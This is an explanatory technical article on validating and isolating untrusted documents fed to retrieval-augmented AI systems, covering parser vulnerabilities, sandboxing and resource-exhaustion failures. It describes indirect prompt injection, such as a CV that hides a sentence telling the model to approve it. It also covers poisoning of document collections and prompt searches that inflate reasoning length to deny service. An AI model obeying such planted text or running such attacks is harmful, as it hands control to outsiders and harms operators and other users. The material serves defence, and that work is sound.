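# Input validation and isolation of untrusted content in AI systems that take in large amounts of data

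## What happens to documents loaded into an AI system?

Input validation means checking data against stated requirements before a program uses it. Isolation means limiting what that data, or any component that has read it, can reach or change. Programmers have used both for decades to protect websites and databases from strangers. Large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, have made both harder because companies now connect them to email, document archives and customer records, much of which outsiders wrote. Content counts as untrusted when its author has no authority to instruct the system, regardless of how it arrived, so even a contract that a supplier sends in good faith is untrusted.

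Suppose a company loads 10,000 supplier contracts into an AI system, each about 6,000 tokens long. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, on average a little shorter than an English word. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so each contract is about 15 pages long and the whole collection is about 150,000 pages, or 60 million tokens. That is far more than a model's context window, the most tokens it can take into account at one time. Google Cloud's *Long context* gives one million tokens as the standard window for Gemini models, and Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the same figure for the larger Claude models. The contracts would fill sixty such windows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of its flagship model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000, so the contracts would fill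 about 65 inputs.

The company could still push everything through the model in pieces. Astra's list price doubles to $20 per million input tokens for long prompts (a prompt is the text that a model receives), so one pass over the collection would cost about $1,200. It would also leave some 65 partial answers for somebody to combine. So the system must select, split or summarise. Most often it splits the documents in advance and selects a few passages for each question. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and the model answers from the passages it finds. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) describes RAG as widely adopted in settings from company archives to healthcare.

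### From the file to the index

Ingestion covers the steps that turn a file into material a model can use, starting with the upload. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a manual for developers who want to store and search documents, describes a service that caps each file at 512 megabytes and 5 million tokens and accepts up to 500 files in a batch. The company would send its 10,000 contracts in 20 batches, and each contract would be far below the size limits. But limits on individual files do little to control quantity, and 10,000 acceptable files can still fill a queue or a disk. A batch can also fail, which would leave the system with 9,500 contracts while its users believe it holds 10,000.

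The system then identifies the file type from the name, a label attached by the sender or the first few bytes, any of which can be misleading. Two components can also identify the same file differently, so a security scanner may check it as a harmless picture before another program opens it as a document. Many formats also need decompression. A modern Word file, for example, is a compressed archive with a different extension. A small archive can expand to many times its size, so limiting file size only at upload does not limit the memory the system will need.

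The file then goes to a parser, software that reads a file format and extracts its text, images or data. A file that triggers certain bugs in a parser can crash it or take control of it, so careful operators run parsers in a sandbox, a restricted environment with only the files, network access and computing resources they grant. Parsers also lose content without any error that an operator would notice. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the guide to an older service that was due to close in August 2026, lists images inside documents among the content that the service could not parse. If a supplier had pasted a price table into a contract as an image, the table would have been missing from the extracted text.

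Nouyep and colleagues put the outer trust boundary at the point where the system acquires a document. They class the preprocessing that follows as internal, with no attack surface of its own, though they add that attackers can reach it indirectly. This classification somewhat understates the risk. The parser is often the first program to interpret untrusted bytes in detail, so it deserves as much suspicion as the upload form.

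The system splits the extracted text into passages. By default, OpenAI uses passages of 800 tokens, each of which repeats the last 400 tokens of the one before. A 6,000-token contract yields 14 passages, and the collection yields 140,000. The overlap helps keep a clause whole when a cut falls in the middle of it, but it cannot help when a limit on liability is on page 2 and the exception is on page 13. Each passage also needs a record of its origin, because a thirty-day notice period is meaningless without the name of the supplier. The regulatory-document system in *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) therefore attaches details such as the exhibit and the year of the case to each passage of 500 to 800 tokens. These details are a simple form of provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and what the system has derived from it.

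Indexing makes the passages searchable. A separate model converts each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In an example from OpenAI, someone asks when people went to the moon. A sentence about the lunar landing of July 1969 scores 65% for similarity of meaning despite sharing no keywords with the question, while a sentence about eating a moon cake shares several words but scores 28%. This works well for finding relevant text, but because it measures similarity of subject, a false passage on the right subject can score as highly as a true one. An attacker can exploit this through poisoning, which means planting content in a document collection, an agent's memory or training data to change later behaviour.

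An answer may also be incomplete if a user asks a question before the system has processed all the files. OpenAI advised developers using its older file-search service to confirm that processing had finished before asking a question. The service waited at most 60 seconds for files attached to a conversation and did not wait for files in the assistant's standing collection.

### From the question to the action

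When an employee asks a question, the system converts it into an embedding too and looks for the nearest passages. Many systems also run a keyword search, then rerank the combined results with another model. OpenAI's current service returns 10 passages by default and 50 at most. Processing ten passages of 800 tokens with Astra costs about 8 cents, compared with the $1,200 for all the documents. Fifty passages total 40,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of the 60 million. The regulatory system in *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* typically assembles 15,000 to 25,000 tokens for a question.

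Ten retrieved passages are usually enough to answer "What notice period did we agree with this supplier?" They are not enough for "Which of our contracts have no termination clause?", because no passage matches a missing clause, and a model given only ten passages can still produce a confidently worded list. Retrieval can also fetch text from a contract that the person asking has no right to see.

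The passages now enter the context window, beside the operator's instructions and the employee's question. Nouyep and colleagues place an inner trust boundary at this point because any text an attacker has put into the collection can directly influence the model's output from here on. A contract uploaded in March might not reach this point until somebody asks about its subject in September.

In the simplest systems, the model's answer goes to a person. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email or a database, that it can operate over several steps. The model still only produces text, but a surrounding program treats certain outputs as requests to send a message or change a record. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent can turn the same error into an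 action that is difficult to reverse. For example, an agent with access to the purchasing system may cancel a contract because it misread the renewal date.

Finally, the system may save notes to a memory that later sessions consult, or the operator may add conversations to the training data for a future model. Long sessions also often involve compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the model's context with a shorter summary to free space. In each case, an error from one contract can persist after the contract itself is no longer in the context. Syed and colleagues warn specifically about memory that carries compromised information from one session to the next.

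Nouyep and colleagues catalogued 38 attacks from 43 publications, 12 of which enter through the documents themselves. They describe a concentration of threats at ingestion. The count reflects what researchers have chosen to study, and 31 of the publications are about attacks while only 9 are about defences. It doesn't measure how often each attack happens outside a laboratory.

### Accidents, attacks and kinds of harm

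Much of what can go wrong does not require an attacker. An employee who loads an entire archive into the system, including duplicates and thousand-page annexes, can exhaust its memory just as an attacker could. But testing ordinary documents is a better guide to accidents than to attacks. If a company checks 200 contracts and finds two extraction errors, it has a fair estimate of how often ordinary contracts will go wrong. It has learned almost nothing about the risk from a supplier who looks for the one file in a million that breaks the parser, or who tries twenty wordings and submits the one that works.

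The resulting harms also fall into three kinds. Harm to availability means that the system stops, slows down or becomes too expensive to run. Harm to correctness means that it keeps running but gives wrong answers, because text went missing, retrieval selected the wrong material or someone planted false information. Harm to authority means that a person with no right to instruct the system determines what it does, for example by getting an agent to forward one supplier's prices to another. Nouyep and colleagues use the traditional computer security classification of confidentiality, integrity and availability, under which a loss of authority would appear as a leak or a corrupted record. We treat it separately because it needs a different remedy. Better text extraction will fix a wrong price, but it won't stop an outsider from operating the company's email.

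### Why a database can keep data and instructions apart

Ordinary software long had the same problem with authority, and for databases there is a very good solution. Most business databases accept commands in a language called SQL. Suppose the company has a web page where staff type a supplier's name to find its contracts, and the program behind the page pastes that name between quotation marks in a command. If somebody searches for O'Neill Haulage, the database reads the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, cannot parse the rest and reports an error. In an attack called SQL injection, someone uses the same flaw on purpose, entering a "name" that closes the quotation and continues with further conditions or commands, and can so read or delete records.

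Validation offers some protection, because the input has a form that a program can check. A date field must hold a date and a supplier number must hold eight digits, and a few lines of code can reject everything else. Names are more awkward, as O'Neill shows. The real cure is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it:

`SELECT * FROM contracts WHERE supplier = ?`

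SQL has a grammar, a fixed set of rules for which commands are well formed and what each part does. The database uses this grammar to settle the command's structure before the name fills the gap. It then treats the name only as a value to compare with other values and does not look for commands in it, whatever characters it contains. This protection does not depend on anyone recognising or anticipating an attack.

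### Why a language model has no such boundary

Prompt injection is text in the input that causes a model to follow instructions from someone without authority to give them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, warns that it is dangerous to assume a cure similar to the one for SQL injection is coming. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats the sentence as an instruction rather than as data. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate never had access to the system.

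In SQL, he argues, the database engine carries out instructions and stores or compares data, and it processes the two differently. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. A contract can't be passed in as a mere value, because the model has to process its meaning to be useful, and it processes the operator's instructions in the same way. A validator can't rely on the form of a sentence either, because English has no rule that separates a sentence about a duty from one that commands it. Contracts consist largely of demands, such as "the supplier shall notify" or "the buyer shall pay", so a filter that removed everything resembling an instruction would remove most of the contract.

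Developers label the parts of a prompt as system instructions, user requests or tool output, and train models to rank them accordingly. These labels have some effect, but they don't separate instructions from data as reliably as a placeholder in a database query does. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal state, which label the model associates with each token. They used identical text under different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the labels' effect. They then tested a conversation about gardening on the model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the classifiers identified the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% with all labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation labeled as user text, so the style of the text outweighed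 its label. They report the same pattern in other models. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Researchers have also tried to define the missing boundary and to build it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition of the separation and a way to estimate it without access to the model's internals. The test takes pairs of an instruction and some data, 9,160 of them in the version that *ASIDE* (2025) describes, and inserts an unrelated instruction into one part or the other. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. *ASIDE* tries to build the distinction into the model's architecture, which would answer David C's objection if it succeeded completely. A parameterised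 query needs no such score because it keeps instructions and data separate for every input. If a model ignores 99 stray instructions in 100, an attacker can still search for one that it follows.

David C writes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be. He suggests that engineers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix the classical kind, but with a language model they should assume that some confusion will remain, reduce its likelihood and impact, and give up the application if the remaining risk is intolerable. He considers the problem urgent because of the history of SQL injection. By his account, those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used SQL but few had mitigated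 the risk, and it took a decade of breaches to establish better defaults.

### Accepting, containing and undoing

Validation checks whether an input should be accepted. For the contracts, a program can confirm that a file really is a PDF, that its expanded size is reasonable and that the supplier exists. It can also pass the text to an input classifier, a model that labels incoming content as acceptable or suspect. The classifier's label is an estimate, unlike the definite result of the size check, and neither can show whether the price in a well-formed contract is the one the parties agreed on.

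Isolation limits what an input can affect once the system has accepted it. The parser can run in a sandbox, and the agent that reads contracts can run without the ability to send email. David C puts most weight on this kind of safeguard, which sits outside the model and constrains the system's actions whatever text reaches it. These limits also make the system less useful, because an assistant that cannot send email cannot send legitimate messages.

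Rollback returns all or part of a system to an earlier saved state so that it can recover from a bad load. It depends heavily on provenance, because to withdraw one contract the company must find the file, its 14 passages, their index entries, and every summary or memory note that drew on them. OpenAI notes that even after a file is removed, search results may include its content for a short period. Restoring the index also does not reverse an invoice payment that an agent has already made based on the contract.

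## How can a file compromise the software that opens it?

A parser is an attractive target because it interprets complicated formats and often has broad access to other systems. A PDF can hold compressed data, fonts, images, scripts, forms and other files, each with its own rules. A format with more features gives an attacker more ways to create unusual situations for the parser, including some that its programmers never considered. The parser also usually runs as an ordinary program on a server, so it can open any file its account can open and connect to any machine the server can reach, often including machines that outsiders can't reach directly. A flaw in the parser can give some of that access to whoever wrote the file.

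Apache Tika is a free library that extracts text from PDF, Word, PowerPoint and many other formats. Its *Security Model* tells users to assume that a hostile file may crash, hang or take over the parsing process. The maintainers do not regard Tika as a security boundary, because it relies on many format libraries that other people wrote, any of which may contain undiscovered flaws.

### The flaw in Apache Tika

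Apache Tika's *Security* credits two Amazon researchers, Paras Jain and Yakov Shafranovich, with reporting a serious flaw that has since been fixed. A PDF can contain an interactive form in a format called XFA, which stores the form as XML, a text format made of nested, labelled elements. An XML document can define an abbreviation, called an external entity, that stands for whatever is at the address of a file or network resource. An XML reader that supports this feature fetches the content at that address and inserts it into the document. This is useful for assembling a manual from many of one's own files, but in a form from a stranger, it lets the stranger choose what the company's server fetches, an attack known as XML external entity injection (XXE). Tika was vulnerable because it did not properly restrict external entities when it read XFA forms.

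According to the *December 8 Advisory* (2025) from Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, an attacker could read sensitive data, exhaust the server's resources or make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf. If the company's parser shares a server with a file that holds the password to its purchasing database, a malicious contract could cause Tika to read that file. If the contents ended up in the extracted text, the system would index them like any other passage. Requests sent from the server are dangerous because internal services often trust any machine on the same network, and in some cloud systems one of those services issues credentials.

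Flaws like this receive a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The first entry, CVE-2025-54988, appeared in August 2025 and named Tika's PDF module. On 4 December the project's vice president, Allison (2025), explained in a correction, *CVE-2025-66516*, that the PDF module was only the entry point. The flaw and its fix were in tika-core, the component that the format modules share. Developers can update the two separately, so a company that updated only its PDF module after the August notice still had the faulty code. Allison also pointed out that in the 1.x releases the PDF parser was in the tika-parsers package, which the August notice did not mention. A company running one of those releases could have searched its software for the PDF module, found nothing and concluded that it was safe.

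The flaw affects tika-core from version 1.13 to 3.2.1, the PDF module from 2.0.0 to 3.2.1, and tika-parsers from 1.13 until 2.0.0. SecurityWeek later gave 2.0.0 as the fixed version of tika-parsers, while Censys gave 1.28.6. Regardless of the tika-parsers version, any system with a tika-core older than 3.2.2 remains vulnerable.

Published severity scores differ too, partly because the usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, has several versions. Scores run from 0 to 10. Censys reported a 10 and attributed it to the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees Tika. The official catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025), now lists an Apache score of 8.4, while OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025), from a database of flaws in open-source software, lists 9.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a 10 under version 4.0 and an 8.4 under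 version 3. The 8.4 and the 9.8 both use version 3.1 and differ only in whether the attacker needs local access or can work over a network. For a company that lets suppliers upload PDFs, the network rating is the better guide, since a supplier can send the server a contract without having an account on it.

Nobody appears to have confirmed an attack that used the flaw. In December 2025 Censys knew of no exploitation and no public demonstration. It counted 565 potentially vulnerable Tika servers, but it could not detect copies of Tika inside other applications, so the true number was probably larger. By 15 January 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had added a note to the MITRE entry that a proof of concept existed, but it had not listed any active exploitation. Radical Notion's *Apache Software Foundation Apache Tika Vulnerabilities* lists 14 published Tika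 flaws, none of them in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. This is mildly reassuring, though an attack that only reads a file may leave few traces.

### Flaws in other loaders

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classified 529 flaws in 77 open-source projects that developers use to build language-model systems. The researchers started with 4,157 entries from vulnerability databases, a bug-bounty platform and security companies, then removed old, irrelevant and duplicate ones. Ordinary programming errors accounted for 431 of the flaws, or 81.5%. The largest group, with 121 flaws, was path traversal, in which a file name or address supplied by an attacker leads a program outside the folder it should stay in. Another 91 were injection flaws, and 76 were failures of access control.

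The other 98 flaws came from features particular to language-model systems, and 54 of those involved loading resources:

| What the software was loading | Kind of flaw | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Running code hidden in the file | 28 |
| Prompt templates | Running code hidden in the template | 7 |
| Model files | Memory errors during parsing | 6 |
| Material for RAG | Inadequate validation | 6 |
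| Datasets | Inadequate validation | 4 |
| Model files | Path traversal | 3 |

The 28 at the top exist because developers often share models in formats that use pickle, Python's method of saving objects, and a pickle file can contain commands that run as soon as a program loads it. Downloading a model in such a format is therefore about as risky as downloading a program.

The fact that RAG material and datasets account for only ten of the 529 flaws is weak evidence that they are safe to load. Of the 529, 348 came from huntr, a platform that pays people to find bugs in AI software, so the counts partly reflect where bounty hunters looked. The sample had only two RAG frameworks, which averaged 10.5 flaws each, compared with 6.9 per project overall. Wang and colleagues searched for projects using terms such as "LLM" and "RAG", which could easily miss a general document library like Tika.

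Wang and colleagues then looked for these projects on the public internet. Of the 63,243 services that responded, 45.6% appeared to have at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. They estimated this from version numbers because they did not attack the services. The abstract's figure of 35.5% for model tampering is a share of the 81,294 pairings of a service with a flaw that they tied to important resources, not a share of services or of flaws.

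Flaws from 2025 and 2026 in the loaders that feed RAG systems follow the same pattern, and most of them let a document read files it should not have access to. The Evernote loader in LangChain, a popular framework for language-model applications, had the same kind of XXE flaw as Tika, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-6984* (2025). Docling, a document converter, accepts files in the typesetting language LaTeX, which can include other files. Rapid7 reports that versions from 2.73.0 until 2.91.0 did not restrict those inclusions to a permitted folder, so private files could appear in the converted text. In Langflow, a tool for building agents, a file being added to the RAG collection could direct the loader to any other file on the server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55447* (2026) rates this flaw 9.6 and lists several affected loaders, all built on one shared component. Tika had another such flaw in July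 2026, in its parser for ISA-Tab, a scientific data format. stack.watch's *Tika Apache Tika* rates it lower, at 5.9, but it too could put the contents of other files into the extracted text.

Flaws in other loaders let an attacker do more than read files. Unstructured, a library that prepares documents for AI systems, could write or overwrite files anywhere on the server when it processed a malicious Outlook message with attachments. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) scores that flaw 9.8, and CISA's note in MITRE's *CVE-2025-64712* lists no exploitation. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-64512 Detail*, a malicious PDF could make the PDF reader pdfminer.six run an attacker's code by loading a pickle file of the attacker's choice. The attacker also had to place that file where the program could read it.

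### Checks before and during parsing

The company can stop many harmful files with a series of checks. The simplest is to restrict file types, so for supplier contracts it might accept only PDF and Word files. That would have blocked the LaTeX, Outlook and ISA-Tab routes, as long as the parser also refused those formats inside an accepted file. It would not have blocked XFA, which is embedded in an ordinary PDF.

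The system should determine a file's type from its content rather than its name, though the Apache Tika project warns that crafted files can defeat its type detection. Some files are valid in two formats at once. Even when two programs agree on the format, they can read the contents differently. A serious Android flaw of 2013 involved an archive with two entries of the same name. One component verified the second entry, while another installed the unverified first. Any scanner that reads files with different software from the parser behind it has this weakness.

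Names and paths inside the file need a separate check. The safest course is to ignore the names senders supply and store every attachment under a name the system generates. If the parser must follow a path, it should first resolve any shortcuts and confirm that the full location is within the working folder. Rapid7 traces the Docling flaw to the lack of such a check. A path check doesn't cover network addresses, and it doesn't protect another supplier's contracts if they are in the same working folder.

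The parser's settings should also disable external references, which for XML means refusing external entities and preferably the declarations that define them. This restriction would have prevented Tika's flaw if properly applied, but every XML reader in every library needs it, and it must stay on. According to stack.watch, Tika's developers limited the expansion of XML entities in 2018 to prevent overload. They then found that Tika reset its XML readers after each document, which could remove the limit after the first one, so a test with a single file would have passed. Apache Tika now treats any setting that the software accepts but silently fails to apply as a security flaw in its own right.

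The most thorough check is to rebuild the file. A program extracts the parts that the company permits, such as text, images and basic layout, and writes them into a new document without scripts, forms, attachments or external links. Security vendors call this content disarm and reconstruction. It can remove dangerous content that no scanner recognises, because the program copies only the permitted parts. A rebuild without XFA would have removed the malicious form before Tika parsed the file.

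Rebuilding a file has drawbacks. If a supplier entered its prices in an XFA form, the rebuilt contract could lose them. Any digital signature on the original will not match the rebuilt file, so the company must keep the original somewhere safe. The rebuilding program is also a parser, and it can have flaws that the untrusted file exploits when the program opens it. A stricter method turns every page into an image and extracts the text with text recognition, which discards almost all of the file's structure but introduces reading errors. OPSWAT, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the question, recommends defences before parsing, during it and throughout development. The advice is sound despite that interest, because a rebuilder cannot be the only protection against flaws in parsers.

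These checks are all meant to protect the software, so a sentence addressed to the model, or text hidden from human readers, can pass every one of them. Text extracted without parsing errors can also be unsafe for other programs. According to Apache Tika, its output can still contain links that run scripts in a browser or cell values that a spreadsheet will treat as formulas, and developers should clean it before passing it on.

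### Confining the parser

The company should also plan for a file that passes every check and takes over the parser. Tika has a partial defense, which its maintainers call sandboxing. Apache Tika's *Security* describes how the library can parse documents in a separate process with limits on memory and time. If a document crashes that process, Tika starts another and the main application keeps running. Apache Tika calls this separation "the primary defense", and it works well against crashes and memory exhaustion. But a separate process normally runs under the same account as the program that started it, with the same access to files and the network, so the separation would not have stopped the parser from fetching an external entity.

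A sandbox meant to prevent theft has to restrict what the process can reach. The kernel, the central component of an operating system, controls the hardware and determines which files each program may open. Programs request services from it through system calls, such as opening a file or a network connection. Confinement methods differ mainly in how much of the kernel the parser can still reach.

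| Method | What confines the parser | Remaining weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | File permissions | Files that every account can read; usually the network | Very low |
| Container | A private view of files, processes and network | Flaws in the kernel, which it shares with the host | Low |
| System-call filter | A list of the requests the kernel will accept | Flaws behind the permitted requests | Low when running, but the list needs upkeep |
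| User-space kernel (Google's gVisor) | A substitute kernel that handles most requests as an ordinary program | Flaws in the substitute and in the few calls it makes to the host | Slower file and network operations; some incompatibility |
| Small virtual machine (Amazon's Firecracker) | A kernel of its own, behind the processor's virtualisation features | Flaws in the virtual machine software or the processor | Memory and start-up time for each machine; suitable hardware |

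These methods work well together. A container usually runs under a restricted account with a system-call filter, and Firecracker comes with a companion program that confines the virtual machine software in a similar way. For untrusted files from many senders, gVisor or Firecracker is worth the extra overhead, since an ordinary container exposes a large, complicated kernel to any code that a malicious file runs.

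But for the Tika flaw, the strength of the isolation would have mattered less than what the company had put inside it. An attacker who hijacks an XML reader does not need to escape if the reader can already reach the password file and a network connection, so even a Firecracker machine would have offered no protection with both inside. Keeping both out of a plain container would have prevented most of the harm.

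Suppose a trusted program copies one contract into such a container, and Tika reads it there and returns plain text. The container holds only Tika, a few system files and the contract. If the contract contains a malicious form, Tika still follows its external references. Requests to the purchasing database or the attacker's server fail because the container has no network access. References to local files can reach only files in the container, which holds no passwords or other contracts. Tika might insert the contents of a harmless system file into the extracted text, which would spoil that one contract's entry in the index.

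This depends on the container being fresh. If 500 contracts go through the same container, a malicious file can read whatever earlier contracts left behind. If it exploits a flaw that lets it run code, such as the one in pdfminer.six, it could also alter the text of every later contract, for example by changing the prices. The company should discard the container after each file, or at least after each supplier. If a new container took half a second to start, using one per contract would add about 83 minutes of machine time for 10,000 contracts, or just over 4 minutes if the work were split across 20 machines.

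Some loaders need network access because they send documents to a remote service for conversion. A separate program can make that one connection and keep the credentials for it, so the parser never holds them. The trusted program that collects the results must also treat them as untrusted and accept only plain text up to a set length, never a pickle file or a path to open.

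## How can an oversized or costly input bring a service down?

On 18 November 2025, an oversized file stopped much of the traffic through Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that the outage was an accident and that the file came from one of its own databases.

The file supplied a machine-learning model with its list of features, the traits the model uses to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. A database query regenerated the file every five minutes. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed its database permissions, which made the details of some underlying tables visible for the first time. The query selected a table's columns without specifying the database, so it began to return the copies in the underlying tables too, which filled the file with duplicates.

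Cloudflare's proxy, the software that every request passes through, accepted at most 200 features because it reserved memory for them in advance. It normally used about 60. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling about 60 features would give only about 120, and the account does not explain how the total passed 200.

The newer version of the proxy had no code to handle a file over the limit, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running with the same file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots turned away many real visitors, while customers who didn't use it noticed nothing.

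Cloudflare gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the start of the failures, and ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, puts it at about 11:30. The cause was hard to find because the network kept recovering. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each run of the query could produce a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence, and engineers suspected an attack. At 13:05 they reduced the damage by moving two services to an earlier version of the proxy. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic. The last services recovered at 17:06.

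Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more switches for turning features off across the network, stop error reports from overloading its machines, and review how each part of the proxy fails. The first change matters most for anyone loading documents, because Cloudflare would no longer assume that its own files are well formed.

### How a small file can fill a large memory

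A limit on upload size would have helped Cloudflare little, and compressed files can get around such a limit. ZIP archives, including Word files, usually use DEFLATE compression, which can encode 258 repeated bytes in as little as two bits. That is a ratio of about 1,032 to 1, so a 10-megabyte file can expand to about 10 gigabytes. A file at the 512-megabyte limit of OpenAI's retrieval service could in theory expand to 528 gigabytes. Archives can also contain other archives that expand in turn, so a program that checks only the outermost one can underestimate the total size.

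Images can also need far more memory than their file size suggests. A program usually decodes an image into three bytes per pixel, so a blank picture of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels needs 1.2 gigabytes, though its file can be little more than a megabyte. Ordinary scans need a lot of memory too. An A4 page scanned in colour at 300 dots per inch takes about 26 megabytes once decoded, so a 15-page contract takes about 390 megabytes, and a server that decoded 100 such contracts at once would need 39 gigabytes.

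If a loader follows a link in a document, the server can keep sending data until the disk is full. The server normally states the length of the download first, but that length can be false or missing. The server can also send only a few bytes a minute. This uses almost no memory, but it occupies a worker (a process that handles one job at a time) for hours.

Plain text can need even more memory than any of these once it reaches the model. For each token, every layer of the model calculates lists of numbers called keys and values, which it consults when it processes later tokens. The server keeps them in the graphics card's memory to avoid recalculating them, in a store called the key-value cache. Each layer has several key-value heads, which each keep one key and one value per token, and the head dimension is the length of each list. The memory needed is:

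`2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens`

The factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes up 327,680 bytes of the cache. One 6,000-token contract takes about 2 gigabytes, 100,000 tokens take about 33 gigabytes, and a million take about 328 gigabytes.

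| Input | Approximate size on arrival | Approximate memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Archive at DEFLATE's maximum ratio | 10 MB | 10 GB |
| Blank image, 20,000 × 20,000 pixels | 1.2 MB | 1.2 GB |
| 100,000 tokens of English text | 0.4 MB | 33 GB |

The text expands about 80 times as much as the worst archive, although it contains nothing malicious or unusual. A company that sends this model 17 ordinary contracts in one request will use those 33 gigabytes.

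The cache also grows with every token the model generates. Reasoning models take particularly large resources to serve because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and even a short question can produce a very long chain of steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a model to write short, natural-looking prompts that trigger these long chains. Across ten models, three of them commercial, the prompts produced an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary questions. In a simulation where 10% of requests were malicious and responses were capped at about 32,000 tokens, the malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. This implies that each malicious request used about 16 times as much computing time as a normal one.

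Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier attack that plants difficult decoy problems in the material a RAG system retrieves. A supplier could use this attack without an account on the company's system if it had a contract in the company's collection. The company might not notice any slowdown if its model provider has plenty of capacity, but it would pay for the extra tokens if it is billed by use.

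### Crashes in a model server

vLLM is an open-source program for running language models on a server. OSV's *vLLM is vulnerable to DoS in Idefics3 vision models via image payload* (2026) describes how an image of a single pixel could stop it. Some programs list an image's colour values before its height and width, and others list them after. With an image this small, vLLM guessed the wrong order and calculated that the image had 17 pieces when it had 9. The mismatch caused an error that no part of the program handled, and the whole engine shut down, taking every other user's request with it.

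The flaw, CVE-2026-22773, affected versions from 0.6.4 until 0.12.0 when they ran models that use the Idefics3 design. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22773* rates its severity 6.5 out of 10 and lists a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, which assumed an attacker would not need an account. CISA had recorded no exploitation by 12 January 2026, according to MITRE's entry of the same title (2026).

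The catalogue classifies this flaw as a failure to limit resources, which is misleading because a one-pixel image needs almost none and no maximum size would have blocked it. The advisory suggests that vLLM reject images below a minimum size and handle the error so that only that request fails. Handling the error is more valuable because it also protects the server from odd images that nobody anticipated.

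A missing limit caused CVE-2026-5497. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-5497*, vLLM from version 0.8.0 accepted any number of frames in a video sent as a series of JPEG images and decoded all of them into memory. An attacker could crash the server without logging in by sending one request with thousands of frames. At three bytes per pixel, 5,000 high-definition frames take about 31 gigabytes. Each frame would pass a limit on the size of a single image, so the server also needs a limit on the whole request. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5497* gives a preliminary severity score of 7.5 and offers no workaround that meets Red Hat's standards for ease of use and stability.

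Even a short piece of text could crash some versions of vLLM before 0.20.0. vLLM uses special markers to show where an image belongs in a prompt, and these versions could treat ordinary text that spelled out the markers as real markers. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44222 vllm* (2026) explains that the software then looked for an image that did not exist and failed. Prompt injection relies on a similar confusion between data and instructions, but this bug can be fixed completely. The server can encode any such text from a user as ordinary characters, much as a parameterised query treats an apostrophe as part of a name.

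### Can long answers slow everybody down?

A few requests can also make a server useless by taking most of its capacity, even if the server is running correctly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ThinkTrap* with prompts of only 20 tokens. They assumed an attacker who can send prompts and see the replies but knows nothing about the model's internals. Their program generated prompts, measured the length of each reply, and adjusted the next prompts towards those that had produced the longest replies. It represented each prompt by 20 adjustable numbers because searching all possible wordings would have taken far too many queries.

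The search was effective on all eight models tested, with each reply capped at 4,096 tokens, though on Llama 3.2 an older method got longer replies when the attacker could make only a few queries. For four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a budget of only 10,000 tokens, which cost about 10 cents for Gemini. Prompts made for one model mostly failed on unrelated models but often worked on models trained on the same set of examples.

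Li and colleagues measured the effect on other users by sending 100 of these prompts to their own server at ten a minute, a rate that commercial services commonly allow. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes. After 80 prompts the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out. Limiting replies to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. A limit of 256 tokens still left the server noticeably slow, and only a limit of 128, too short for most uses, kept it stable.

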